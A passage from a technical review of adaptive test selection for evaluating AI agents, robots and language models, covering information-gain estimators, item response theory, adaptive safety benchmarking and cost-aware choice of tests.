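Multilevel estimators can remove the bias. In the version that Takashi Goda and colleagues published in 2022, the tester starts with a rough estimate from a few inner samples, then adds the correction from doubling their number, the correction from doubling it again, and so on without end. This infinite sum has no bias. She can't compute all of it, so she picks one term at random and divides it by the probability of picking it. Terms that need more computation must be picked rarely enough to keep the average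 computation finite, but not so rarely that dividing by a tiny probability makes the estimates vary wildly. Rainforth and colleagues explain that most problems allow both, and that the method's error then shrinks at the usual rate for random sampling. Each sample takes more computation, though, and when they wrote their review in 2023, nobody had compared the method in practice with the variational methods.

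### When the surrogate is a neural network

All these methods need samples from the posterior. A neural network doesn't provide them automatically, because training produces one set of weights and so one pass probability for each test. With only one prediction per test, the total uncertainty equals the noise, so every test gets an EIG of zero.

The tester needs several networks that all fit the existing results but may predict different results for new tests. She can train an *ensemble*, a handful of networks with different random starting weights, and treat each one as a posterior sample. *Dropout* takes less computation. It randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, and if she leaves it on while making predictions, each random pattern acts as a slightly different network. Anwar and colleagues used dropout this way for their robot evaluations.

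Suppose three of five networks predict a 90% chance that an agent will pass a task, and the other two predict 10%. The average is 58% and the estimated EIG is 0.51 bits. If all five predicted 58%, the EIG would be zero.

Disagreement between networks is only a proxy for uncertainty about the agent. Networks with the same architecture and training data can make the same mistake. If no earlier agent was ever tested on legal questions, all five networks may still predict a 90% chance of passing them, and the tester will skip the questions she knows least about. A small ensemble can also miss unlikely possibilities. If the posterior gives a 1% chance that the agent fails a whole category, five perfect posterior samples would all miss this 95% of the time. Dropout can instead overstate uncertainty. The amount of disagreement depends partly on the fraction of units switched off, so with a fixed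 fraction the networks may keep disagreeing even after plenty of data, and the tester will keep repeating tests from which she can learn little.

### When choosing one test at a time works

The six-step calculation is *greedy*: it picks the test with the highest immediate gain and ignores what that test would make possible later. In some problems this is provably almost as good as planning ahead. Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause showed in 2011 that a greedy rule gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best adaptive plan with the same number of tests. Their main condition is *adaptive submodularity*, which means that the expected benefit of a test never rises as more results come in. (Extra results must also never reduce the benefit on average.)

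Tests without noise satisfy the condition if the benefit is the prior probability that the results rule out. Let a be the total prior probability of the remaining possibilities that predict a pass, and b the same for a fail. A pass has probability a/(a + b) and rules out b, while a fail has probability b/(a + b) and rules out a, so the expected benefit is 2ab/(a + b). Further results cannot increase a or b, so they cannot increase the expected benefit. The test with the highest expected benefit splits the remaining probability most evenly, and EIG picks the same test.

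With noisy tests, EIG doesn't satisfy the condition, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to it. In the earlier example, a fail on the second run of test B would raise the EIG of another run from 0.182 bits to 0.278.

Golovin, Krause and Debajyoti Ray showed in 2010 that greedy rules can do very badly when results are noisy. A greedy rule can fail even on a multiple-choice question with two options. The tester wants to know whether an agent chooses by content or by position, and she can put the correct option first or second. She thinks four kinds of agent are equally likely.

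| Agent | Correct option first | Correct option second |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Pass | Pass |
| Believes the wrong answer | Fail | Fail |
| Always picks the first option | Pass | Fail |
| Always picks the second option | Fail | Pass |

An agent that chooses by content has a 50% chance of passing whichever order the tester puts the options in, and so does an agent that chooses by position. Each test alone therefore has an EIG of zero. But running both tests gives the full 1 bit, because the two results agree if the agent chooses by content and differ if it chooses by position. The greedy rule scores tests one at a time, so it will first run any other test in the pool that has an EIG of even 0.01 bits.

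The tester could avoid the trap by trying to learn which of the four kinds of agent she has, which would give the first test an EIG of 1 bit. But in larger problems, she might waste tests on distinctions she doesn't care about, such as which position the agent prefers. The 2010 paper proposes a different score. It links every two possibilities that have different labels, which makes four links here, and removes a link once a result rules out either possibility. A pass with the correct option first leaves only "knows the right answer" and "always picks the first option". That removes three of the four links, so the first test gets a high score. This measure does satisfy adaptive submodularity, so the greedy rule's guarantee holds again.

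Another solution is to search further ahead, but the computation required grows very quickly. With 500 pass/fail tests, planning two steps means considering about 499,000 combinations of first test, first result and second test. Planning three steps means considering about 497 million.

### Learning a policy in advance

The tester can also do the planning before the evaluation starts. A *design policy* is a rule that takes the results so far and returns the next test. (It is unrelated to any robot policies being evaluated.) The greedy rule is one such policy, but it has to update the posterior and search for the test with the highest EIG at every step (*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

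Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), which Adam Foster, Desi Ivanova and others introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to be the policy. Each round draws a value of θ from the prior, has the network choose a sequence of tests, and simulates their outcomes with the surrogate model. It then uses a contrastive bound to score the total information from the sequence, and adjusts the network to raise that score. In the multiple-choice example, a policy that tested the question in both orders would score 1 bit, so training would favour it even though the first test gives no information by itself. During the real evaluation, the network picks each test almost instantly.

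Rainforth and colleagues report that DAD and its successors chose better experiments than greedy methods did. They say this is because the policies plan ahead and avoid the errors that come from approximating the posterior at every step.

In *TestBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with less clear results. They trained several kinds of policy on eight simulated problems, including locating hidden sources and measuring how a drug moves through the body. Every method got 12 hours on the same hardware. No method was best on every problem, and on several problems a well-tuned list of experiments fixed in advance did about as well as the adaptive policies. One learned policy, ALINE, did worse than random choice on several problems. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest this was partly because its training rewarded each choice only for its immediate gain.

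They also found that details of the setup can matter more than the choice of method. On the source-finding problem, giving one version of DAD the step number as an input raised its information from 5.7 to 14.3 nats. This makes sense, because an experiment that is useful only in combination with later ones is worthless on the last step. The contrastive ceiling also mattered. With 2,000 contrastive samples, DAD's training score came close to its limit of 7.6 nats within an hour, and after that the score hardly differed between a good policy and a better one. In a separate set of three-hour runs, raising the number of samples from 256 to 4,096 increased the information the policy actually collected from 12.6 to 14.6 nats. Going up to 16,384 made no clear difference, even though it left time for only half as many training steps.

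DAD fixes its policy before the first real result, whereas the later *Step-DAD* (2025) keeps refining the policy during the experiment. *JADAI* (2025) trains the policy together with a second network that estimates the posterior. *ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) trains the policy together with a network that makes the final decision, and scores both by the loss from that decision. If the goal is to estimate a pass rate, for example, the second network outputs an estimate and the loss can be its squared error. Training on this loss avoids the nested average. If the decision is to report a probability for each value of θ and the loss is logarithmic, the method maximises EIG, as in Bernardo's argument. ACTION-BED gained the most information on the source-finding problem in Kerrigan and colleagues' comparison, at least 18.6 nats, although Rainforth co-wrote both papers.

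Language models can learn such policies too. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained two models to play Twenty Questions, partly because yes-or-no answers make EIG easy to calculate. The smaller model's success rate more than doubled. In two of four settings, the trained models beat BED-LLM, a method that computes the EIG of proposed questions at every turn. They also cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run. However, they don't plan far ahead, because the reward counted the EIG of one question plus whether the model found the answer within three turns.

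Training a policy makes most sense for a tester who will use it many times, such as on every new version of an agent. The policy also depends on the surrogate model, since it was trained only on simulated results.

### Choosing several tests at once

A tester who wants to run tests in parallel has to choose a batch before seeing any of its results. Picking the tests with the highest individual EIGs can fill the batch with near-duplicates. Suppose the company can run two tasks at once, and its pool contains test B, a reworded copy that always gives the same result as B, and a third task that weak agents pass 25% of the time and strong ones 75%. B and its copy each have an EIG of 0.278 bits, while the third task has 0.189. Choosing by individual EIG would select B and its copy, but together they give only 0.278 bits because the second result is redundant. B and the third task together give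 0.401 bits.

The tester should therefore score the batch as one big test whose outcome is the full list of results. Ten pass/fail tests have 1,024 possible lists of results and 20 have more than a million, so she soon has to sample them. There are also about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten tests from 500, too many to score them all, so BatchBALD builds the batch one test at a time, each time adding the test that raises the joint score most. If the outcomes are independent once the target is known, the resulting batch has at least 63% of the EIG of the best possible batch. Rainforth and colleagues note that the EIG can still be hard to compute for the large batches common in active learning.

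Joint scoring also finds tests that are useful only together. The two versions of the multiple-choice question score 0 bits separately and 1 bit as a pair. Building the batch one test at a time could still miss them, because neither version raises the score until the other is in the batch.

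## How is the next question chosen for a language model?

Testers of language models usually take their surrogate model from *item response theory* (IRT), which educational researchers developed for exams. IRT assigns each system under test an ability, θ, and assumes that the system's chance of passing a question depends only on θ and a few fixed properties of the question.

### Difficulty and discrimination

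The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each question a single property, its difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty share a scale. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. The scale has no natural zero, so testers usually set the average ability of some reference group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

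In the Rasch model, every question separates weak models from strong ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this restriction by giving each question a discrimination, a:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 1, a model one unit below the question's difficulty has a 27% chance of passing, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance. The chances are 5% and 95% if a is 3, but 45% and 55% if a is 0.2.

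A question with very low discrimination may be faulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many such questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, random tests of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while adaptive tests of the same length, which favour questions with high discrimination, contained 0.01.

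The two-parameter model also works for safety tests, where a "pass" means a safe response. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted it to six safety benchmarks. They rejected the Rasch model because some prompts separated safe models from unsafe ones much more sharply than others did.

On a multiple-choice question, even a very weak model will sometimes guess correctly. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a third parameter, c, for this minimum chance of a correct answer, giving p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). The extra parameter didn't help everywhere. On WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense pronoun puzzles, their strictest test estimated ability more accurately without c, but needed 198 questions, compared with 70 when c was included.

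### Calibrating the questions

Before running an adaptive test, the tester needs to know the difficulty and discrimination of every question. She gets them from a table of earlier models' answers, with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Software finds the values of these parameters, and of the models' abilities, that best fit the table. After this *calibration*, she keeps the question parameters fixed, so the only unknown for a new model is its ability.

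In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) take a shortcut by giving all questions the same discrimination and setting each question's difficulty to log((1 − p̂)/p̂), where p̂ is the earlier models' average score on that question. An average of 80% gives a difficulty of −1.39, and an average of 20% gives 1.39.

The amount of calibration data varies a lot. Hofmann and colleagues used the results of 102 models from a public leaderboard, and Li and colleagues used more than 3,400 models for each benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 models for two of their benchmarks. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,815 confidential questions from a Chinese medical exam, with parameters based on the answers of more than 40,000 students.

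If no results exist yet for calibrating the questions, the tester has to generate them. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models on every question at four settings of randomness, the equivalent of 68 full evaluations. Each later adaptive test used about 2% of the questions, so it takes roughly 70 such tests to save as much computation as the calibration used. The tester will also have to recalibrate as models improve.

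A single ability can't describe everything a model does. Hofmann and colleagues first estimated one ability across six benchmarks. A model called Amber-6.7B gave less truthful answers as its training went on, but its estimated ability on the truthfulness benchmark rose, because the surrogate relied mostly on questions that followed the general upward trend. They then switched to estimating a separate ability for each benchmark.

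Like the BALD formula, IRT also assumes that a model's answers are independent given its ability. Li and colleagues checked this by looking for pairs of questions whose results were still correlated after accounting for ability. Depending on the benchmark, between 0.2% and 2.1% of pairs had a remaining correlation above 0.2.

### Fisher information

*Fisher information* measures how sharply an outcome's probability responds to a small change in ability, relative to the outcome's noise. If p′ is the slope of the pass probability at ability θ, then

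I(θ) = (p′)² / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is the variance of a pass/fail outcome. In the two-parameter model the slope is a × p(1 − p), which gives

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

Among questions with the same discrimination a, information depends only on p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of passing. This product is 0.25 for a question the model passes half the time, 0.09 at a pass probability of 90%, and 0.0099 at 99%. One question that the model passes half the time therefore gives as much information as 2.8 questions that it passes 90% of the time, or 25 that it passes 99% of the time. If even the weakest model would pass a quarter of the time by guessing, the most informative question has a pass probability of about 68%, and its information is 0.155a² instead of 0.25a².

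A question with higher discrimination (a) gives more information only about models whose ability is near the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, information is proportional to the square of a, so a question with a = 2 gives four times as much as one with a = 1. For a model two units above or below the difficulty, the question with a = 2 gives less (0.07 against 0.10), because the model is almost certain to pass or fail it.

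Fisher information is closely related to EIG. Suppose the tester's posterior for θ is narrow, with variance σ². Over such a short range, the pass probability is nearly a straight line with slope p′, so its variance across the posterior is about (p′)²σ². BALD subtracts the average entropy from the entropy of the average probability. For any smooth curve, that difference is about minus half the curve's second derivative times the variance. The entropy of a pass/fail outcome, in nats, has second derivative −1/(p(1 − p)). Therefore

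EIG ≈ ½ × (p′)²σ² / (p(1 − p)) = ½σ²I(θ) = ½σ²a²p(1 − p) nats

This agrees with the earlier Gaussian formula, ½ log(1 + s²/n²). A question behaves like a measurement of ability with noise variance 1/I(θ), and when s²/n² is small, log(1 + s²/n²) is close to s²/n². For example, if σ is 0.3 and a is 1, a question with a 50% chance of a pass has an EIG of about 0.011 nats, or 0.016 bits.

When the posterior is narrow, the question with the most Fisher information also has the highest EIG, because σ² is the same for every candidate question.

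### When the two criteria disagree

Most published systems for testing language models choose the question that maximises Fisher information, not EIG. The systems by Hofmann, Li, Spagliardi, Balkır, Zheng and their colleagues all do this, following the practice in exams for people. Fisher information is also simpler to compute, because the tester evaluates one formula at her current best estimate instead of averaging over the whole posterior.

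The two criteria can lead to different choices when the posterior is wide, which is mainly at the start of a test. Suppose the tester's best estimate of θ is 0, and she is choosing between two questions. The first has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and the second has difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 3.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information at θ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
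| EIG if the posterior standard deviation is 1 | 0.14 bits | 0.22 bits |
| EIG if the posterior standard deviation is 0.2 | 0.007 bits | 0.003 bits |

A model with an ability of exactly 0 would almost certainly fail the second question, so that question has low Fisher information at that ability. But the tester isn't sure that the ability is 0. She could tell quite reliably from the model's answer whether its ability is above or below 1.5, so the second question is the better choice while she thinks both are possible. Once her uncertainty has shrunk to 0.2, the first question also has the higher EIG.

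The disagreement may not last long. Three well-matched questions with a discrimination of 2 are enough to cut the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.5. In a test of 30 or more questions, the later ones can therefore make up for a few poor choices at the start, but in a test of six they may not.

### One run from start to finish

An adaptive test with IRT follows the usual testing loop. The tester's prior for the new model's ability is typically a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so her first estimate is 0. She chooses the question with the highest value of the acquisition function, a²p(1 − p), at the current estimate. After each answer, she updates the estimate to the peak or mean of the posterior. She stops after a fixed number of questions or once the estimate is precise enough.

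Suppose every question has a discrimination of 1.5, and the model passes a first question with a difficulty of 0. The estimate, taken as the posterior peak, moves from 0 to 0.49, so the next question should have a difficulty of about 0.5. If the model fails that question, the estimate drops to 0.13. If it passes, the estimate rises to 0.87, and the following question is harder.

Spagliardi and colleagues measure precision by the standard error, 1/√(1 + ΣI), where ΣI is the total Fisher information of the questions asked so far and the 1 comes from the prior. A question with a discrimination of 1.5 provides at most 0.5625 units of information, so it takes at least 18 such questions to reach a standard error of 0.3 and at least 176 to reach 0.1.

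Zheng and colleagues stopped testing at 0.3. Their medical questions had an average discrimination of 1.01, so the formula gives about 40 questions when every question is perfectly matched to the model. Their tests of 38 language models used about 37 questions on average, or 1.3% of the question bank. The tests could use slightly fewer than 40 because the selection rule tends to pick questions with above-average discrimination.

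In one experiment, instead of using a fixed threshold, Hofmann and colleagues ended each test when the standard error fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When they tested a model this way at successive stages of its training, the test took about 20 questions at the beginning of training and more than 80 midway through.

Balkır and colleagues test several models together and stop when they are 95% confident about the order of every neighbouring pair, or when the budget runs out. They report a tie when a pair remains too close to order. Stopping early took 32% fewer questions than giving every model as many as the most heavily tested one, and made the ranking only slightly less accurate.

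Li and colleagues combine a precision threshold with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. On two benchmarks, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 both led to tests of about 30 questions, so the minimum, not the threshold, determined their length.

At the end, the tester reports the model's estimated ability and the standard error of that estimate. The raw pass rate would be misleading, because a model that keeps getting questions matched to its ability will pass about half of them however strong it is.

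### Agreement with full results

Li and colleagues checked the adaptive test against two measures they treated as the truth: the ability estimated from a model's answers to the whole question bank, and its accuracy on the full benchmark. They predicted accuracy by combining the model's answers so far with the surrogate's predictions for the other questions. The table gives the average errors for their strictest threshold, 0.1, and for random samples of 100 questions. Ability errors are in units of the ability scale, and accuracy errors are in percentage points.

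| Benchmark | Adaptive questions | Ability error, adaptive | Ability error, random | Accuracy error, adaptive | Accuracy error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The adaptive tests measured ability at least as well as the random samples on all five benchmarks, with fewer questions. But the random samples predicted accuracy better on three of the five. Their advantage was small on TruthfulQA and ARC, where they also used more questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the adaptive test's prediction error was 50% higher.

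Ability is an easier standard for the adaptive test to meet, because the whole-bank ability and the adaptive estimate rely on the same question parameters. A mistake in those parameters can affect both and go unnoticed. The result also depends on how the researchers calculate the "true" ability. Li and colleagues kept the adaptive tests the same but switched from one standard estimator to another, and the adaptive error on HellaSwag fell from 0.157 to 0.087.

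Zheng and colleagues also treated the ability estimated from the whole question bank as the truth, and found a correlation of 0.988 between the short and full tests. Much of the saving probably came from stopping early. Their questions varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.20 in difficulty and 0.08 in discrimination. Most of them are therefore about equally informative for a model of average ability, and a random selection would have done almost as well. Adaptive choice would help more with very strong or very weak models, because the few questions at the extremes of difficulty measure them best.

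### Agreement with rankings

Hofmann and colleagues tested six language models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. They wanted to know whether a model's score on one benchmark would predict its performance on another benchmark of the same skill, so they compared the rank predicted from the first with the model's actual rank by accuracy on the second. For example, they checked ranks on HellaSwag against ranks on WinoGrande, since both test common sense. The table shows the average number of places between the predicted and actual ranks.

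| Questions | Random questions, scored by pass rate | Random questions, scored by ability | Adaptive questions, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

The middle column separates the effects of the method's two parts. At 100 questions, the full method improved on pass rates from random questions by 8.2 places. Scoring by ability accounts for 6.3 of those places, and choosing the questions adaptively accounts for the other 1.9. A tester could get most of this improvement by asking random questions and scoring them with IRT.

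Choosing questions adaptively steadied the scores more than scoring by ability did. Hofmann and colleagues measured how much a model's score jumped from one point in its training to the next. With 100 questions, the measure was 19.8 for pass rates on random questions, 17.8 for ability scores on random questions, and 6.1 for the adaptive test. Steadier scores would help a developer see whether training is still improving a model.

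Spagliardi and colleagues treated the ranking by safety score on the full benchmark as the true ranking. They repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the prompts on the rest, and calculated the rank correlation between the ten models' results on a short test and their results on the full benchmark. The table gives the number of prompts at which the adaptive test first reached a correlation of 0.90, along with the correlation for a random sample of the same size. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 by about 3,000 prompts, the longest test they tried.

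| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | about 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The most striking result is on AIR-Bench, where the adaptive test used six prompts instead of 5,694, a 99.9% reduction. But random sampling needed only 38 prompts, a 99.3% reduction, to reach a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the adaptive test.

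On SafetyBench, random sampling reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues had expected adaptive choice to help most on benchmarks where discrimination varies widely, as it does on SafetyBench. One possible explanation is that calibration used only 19 models, so each prompt's estimated difficulty and discrimination rest on just 19 pass/fail results. A rule that picks prompts with the highest estimated discrimination will tend to pick those whose estimates are too high by chance. This can't be the full explanation, because the biology benchmark also had 19 calibration models, and the adaptive test did slightly better than random there.

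A fixed list of prompts often did nearly as well as an adaptive test. One method builds the list by repeatedly adding the prompt that most reduces the total standard error across the calibration models. A six-prompt list built this way reached a correlation of 0.88 on AIR-Bench.

Balkır and colleagues extended the method to tasks such as translation and summarisation, where an answer gets a score between 0 and 1. They use the IRT curve as the expected score, μ, and assume normally distributed noise with variance μ(1 − μ)/a². The rule for choosing questions stays the same, except that a²μ(1 − μ) replaces a²p(1 − p). They leave out another term in this model's Fisher information, (1 − 2μ)²/2, which arises because the amount of noise also depends on ability. Including it changed the choices on only one dataset, where it shifted them towards questions with nearly certain scores and cut the rank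 correlation from 0.67 to 0.38.

The experiment compared three ways of choosing questions, each with a budget worth 20 questions per model. Each was used to rank groups of four models on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, and the results were checked against the ranking from a full evaluation. The adaptive method reached an average Kendall correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random sampling and 0.71 for a fixed list of informative questions. If there are no ties, about 88%, 81% and 86% of pairs, respectively, were in the right order. The adaptive method beat random sampling on seven of the nine combinations. Its results were much closer to those of the fixed list, and each of these two came first on four combinations.

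The adaptive method also shows which parts of a ranking are reliable. Its confident judgments about pairs were right 99% of the time. The method was conservative, though, and called 51% of pairs ties, compared with 26% in the full evaluation.

The fixed list was less reliable with unfamiliar models. In another experiment, Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from three developers and ranked models from three others. The adaptive method averaged 0.76 and the fixed list 0.63. On TruthfulQA, the fixed list put the new models in roughly reverse order.

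### Reusing the same questions

If every test starts from an estimate of 0 and always picks the question with the most information, every model gets the same first question. There are only two possible second questions, one after a pass and one after a fail, and at most four possible third questions. Models of similar ability will keep getting nearly the same test. Educational testers call the share of examinees who see a question its *exposure*.

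High exposure makes a benchmark easier to cheat on. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could optimise their models for the questions the method predictably selects. A faulty question with high estimated discrimination would also affect almost every result.

The usual remedy is to add randomness. Li and colleagues choose at random from the five most informative questions, which loses little information when the bank has many good ones. Two models' tests had between 11% and 24% of their questions in common, depending on the benchmark and the threshold. This is much less than the 100% of a fixed list, but still a lot of reuse. On HellaSwag, the adaptive tests shared 11% of their questions, while two random tests of 41 questions from the bank of 5,600 would share less than 1%. Every model also got the same first question, because the random choice began with the second. Zheng and colleagues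 avoid this by picking the first question at random.

Randomness can't help if the question bank is too small. Li and colleagues also ran separate tests for individual MMLU subjects. College chemistry had 77 usable questions, and with the strictest threshold every model had to answer all of them.

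## How are tests chosen when they differ in cost?

The savings from the adaptive tests for language models were counted in questions, which makes sense if every question costs about the same. Agent tasks vary much more in cost, from 8 cents to $32 each in the records that Ndzomga studied. EIG ignores price, so a tester who follows it will choose a $32 task over an 8-cent one even when the expected gain is only slightly larger.

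### Information per unit cost

Testers usually divide each test's EIG by its cost and run the test with the highest ratio. The cost can be in dollars, minutes or any other unit, as long as it is the same for every test. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) applies this rule to surveys, where each option is a question put to a particular respondent and the cost can depend on both.

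Again, the company wants to know whether its agent is weak or strong, and starts at 50%. It can run test B for $10 or another test, D, for $4.

| Test | Weak agent passes | Strong agent passes | EIG (bits) | Cost | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 80% | 0.278 | $10 | 0.028 |
| D | 25% | 75% | 0.189 | $4 | 0.047 |

One run of test B is more informative than one run of D, but D provides more information per dollar. Two runs of D cost $8 and have a combined EIG of 0.332 bits, so the company would expect to learn more from them than from one run of B, and would save $2.

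The tester often doesn't know a test's exact cost beforehand, because an agent might finish a task in ten steps or in several hundred. She can divide the expected information gain by the expected cost instead. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) proves that this version of the rule is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its disadvantage against the best possible strategy becomes negligible as the budget grows. One of the conditions is that no test can cost more than a fixed maximum.

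If all tests cost the same, a tester who ranks them by the ratio of expected information gain to cost picks the same test at $1 each as at $1,000 each, though one might expect more caution when costs are high. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) makes this criticism of a related rule for finding the best setting of a system, but also notes that the rule works well on many practical problems.

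The company also can't use the ratio to decide when to stop testing, because some test always has the highest ratio. To decide that, it needs to put a dollar value on information. At $30 a bit, B is worth $8.34, which is less than its price, while D is worth $5.67 and costs $4.

### Spending a fixed budget

The ratio rule can waste most of a small budget. Suppose the company has $10 and its pool contains only B and a $1 question, E, which 35% of weak agents and 65% of strong ones pass. Each agent always answers E the same way, so repeating it adds no information. E has an EIG of 0.066 bits, which at $1 is more than twice B's rate per dollar. The company therefore runs E first and has $9 left, which is too little for B. Its expected gain is 0.066 bits, whereas running B instead would have given 0.278.

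Excluding tests that exceed the budget doesn't prevent this. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores each experiment an AI research agent designs by dividing its information by its cost, and gives zero to any that exceeds the budget. The cost includes setting up the experiment and repeating it. For example, six interventions with nine random seeds cost 7.75 units, just within a budget of 8. This works for judging a single experiment, but in the company's case both tests are within the budget at the start, and B exceeds what remains only after E has run.

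Choosing the best set of tests for a fixed budget is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Experimental Design* (2013) shows that this version is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper measures value by the logarithm of a determinant, which is twice the EIG in a linear Gaussian model.

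A simple safeguard is to compare two plans, one that follows the ratio rule and one that runs only the most informative test the budget allows. The tester uses the plan with the higher EIG, which in the example means running B. If the gains from different tests add up, the better plan provides at least half of the largest total gain possible within the budget. This is because the ratio rule's tests, plus the first one that no longer fits, together provide at least as much gain as any set of tests within the budget. Either the ratio rule's tests or that one extra test must therefore provide at least half. Gains usually overlap, so EIG doesn't come with quite this guarantee.

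The problem mostly goes away when the budget is large, because the money left over is less than the price of one test, which is then a small share of the total.

### Switching between robot tasks

In robot testing, the cost of a trial also depends on the trial before it, because changing the task takes extra work. Anwar and colleagues included this *switching cost* in their method for choosing which policy to test on which task.

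The surrogate model represents each task by an embedding of its written description, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for descriptions with similar meanings. Each policy also has an embedding, and a small neural network uses the two to predict the distribution of outcomes, which can be a pass probability or a spread of scores. This lets the model generalise between tasks, so a policy's failure to close a drawer could lower its predicted score for closing a cabinet.

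To calculate BALD, Anwar and colleagues run the network ten times with dropout, which is few enough to make the EIG of a test like B look about 10% too low on average. They then adjust the result for the cost of switching:

score = EIG / (1 + λ × switching cost)

The weight λ controls how strongly the procedure avoids switching tasks. Each trial costs 0.5 units, and a switch costs between 0 and 3. The procedure runs the chosen pair three times, so one choice costs 1.5 units without a switch and up to 4.5 with one. If λ is 2/3, the formula ranks pairs in the same order as expected information gain divided by total cost. The procedure makes one choice in ten at random.

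Anwar and colleagues replayed this procedure on four sets of existing results. Two came from real robots running the control systems HAMSTER and OpenVLA. The other two came from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot tasks. One compared different policies, and the other compared checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training.

| Data | Tasks | Policies or checkpoints | Pairs |
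|---|---|---|---|
| HAMSTER | 81 | 5 | 405 |
| OpenVLA | 29 | 4 | 116 |
| MetaWorld, policies | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| MetaWorld, checkpoints | 50 | 11 | 550 |

Each experiment lasted 1,500 evaluation steps and was repeated with three random seeds. Choosing by EIG estimated the mean performance of the pairs at a lower cost than random choice did, but it was only slightly better at fitting the full distribution of outcomes, and not consistently. The full distribution matters because a robot that always gets halfway through a task can have the same mean score as one that finishes it half the time and otherwise does nothing.

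Some of the savings may come from switching tasks less often rather than from choosing more informative policy-task pairs. A tester who picks pairs at random from 81 tasks will change task almost every time, and the most expensive switches account for two thirds of the cost of a choice. She could avoid much of this switching by picking a task at random and trying every policy on it before moving on. The choice of pairs also matters most early in the run, because 1,500 steps are enough to try all 550 pairs in the largest dataset more than twice. Three seeds are too few to settle small differences.

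The conference version by Anwar and colleagues, published in September 2025, reports a "50% reduction in estimates of the mean performance given a fixed cost budget", which presumably means the error in those estimates fell by half.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. The first is that their method looks only one step ahead, which matters most when switching tasks is expensive. For example, another choice on the current task might give 0.08 bits for 1.5 units, or 0.053 bits per unit. On a new task, each of five policies would give 0.2 bits, but the switch costs 3 units. A single choice there would give 0.2 bits for 4.5 units, or 0.044 bits per unit, so the method stays on the current task. But trying all five policies on the new task would require only one switch. If their information doesn't overlap, the tester would get 1 bit for 10.5 units, or 0.095 bits per unit. A method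 that looks further ahead could find this plan.

Another limitation is the assumption that every trial has the same execution cost. A failed attempt might run until the time limit or leave a mess for somebody to clear up. The surrogate also tends to overfit when it has few results, so the EIG scores are least reliable at the start.

Liao and colleagues later tried the same type of surrogate with BALD on their real robot, as one of six combinations, without including switching costs. With a budget of 100 trials, active methods typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. When they measured the fit of the whole predicted distribution, the saving was 50 to 65 trials.

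The distribution improved more than the mean here, the opposite of what Anwar and colleagues found. The surrogates may partly explain this, because random testing always used a Gaussian process while the active methods also used neural networks. The best combination overall was BALD with an ensemble of networks, whereas Anwar and colleagues had used BALD with dropout.

### Cheap and expensive graders

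Grading an answer also costs money, and a tester can decide how much to spend on each one. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) work out when an expensive grader is worth paying for. They call the expensive grader, such as a human expert, the *strong rater*, and the cheap one, such as a small language model, the *weak rater*. They aim to estimate the average grade the strong rater would give.

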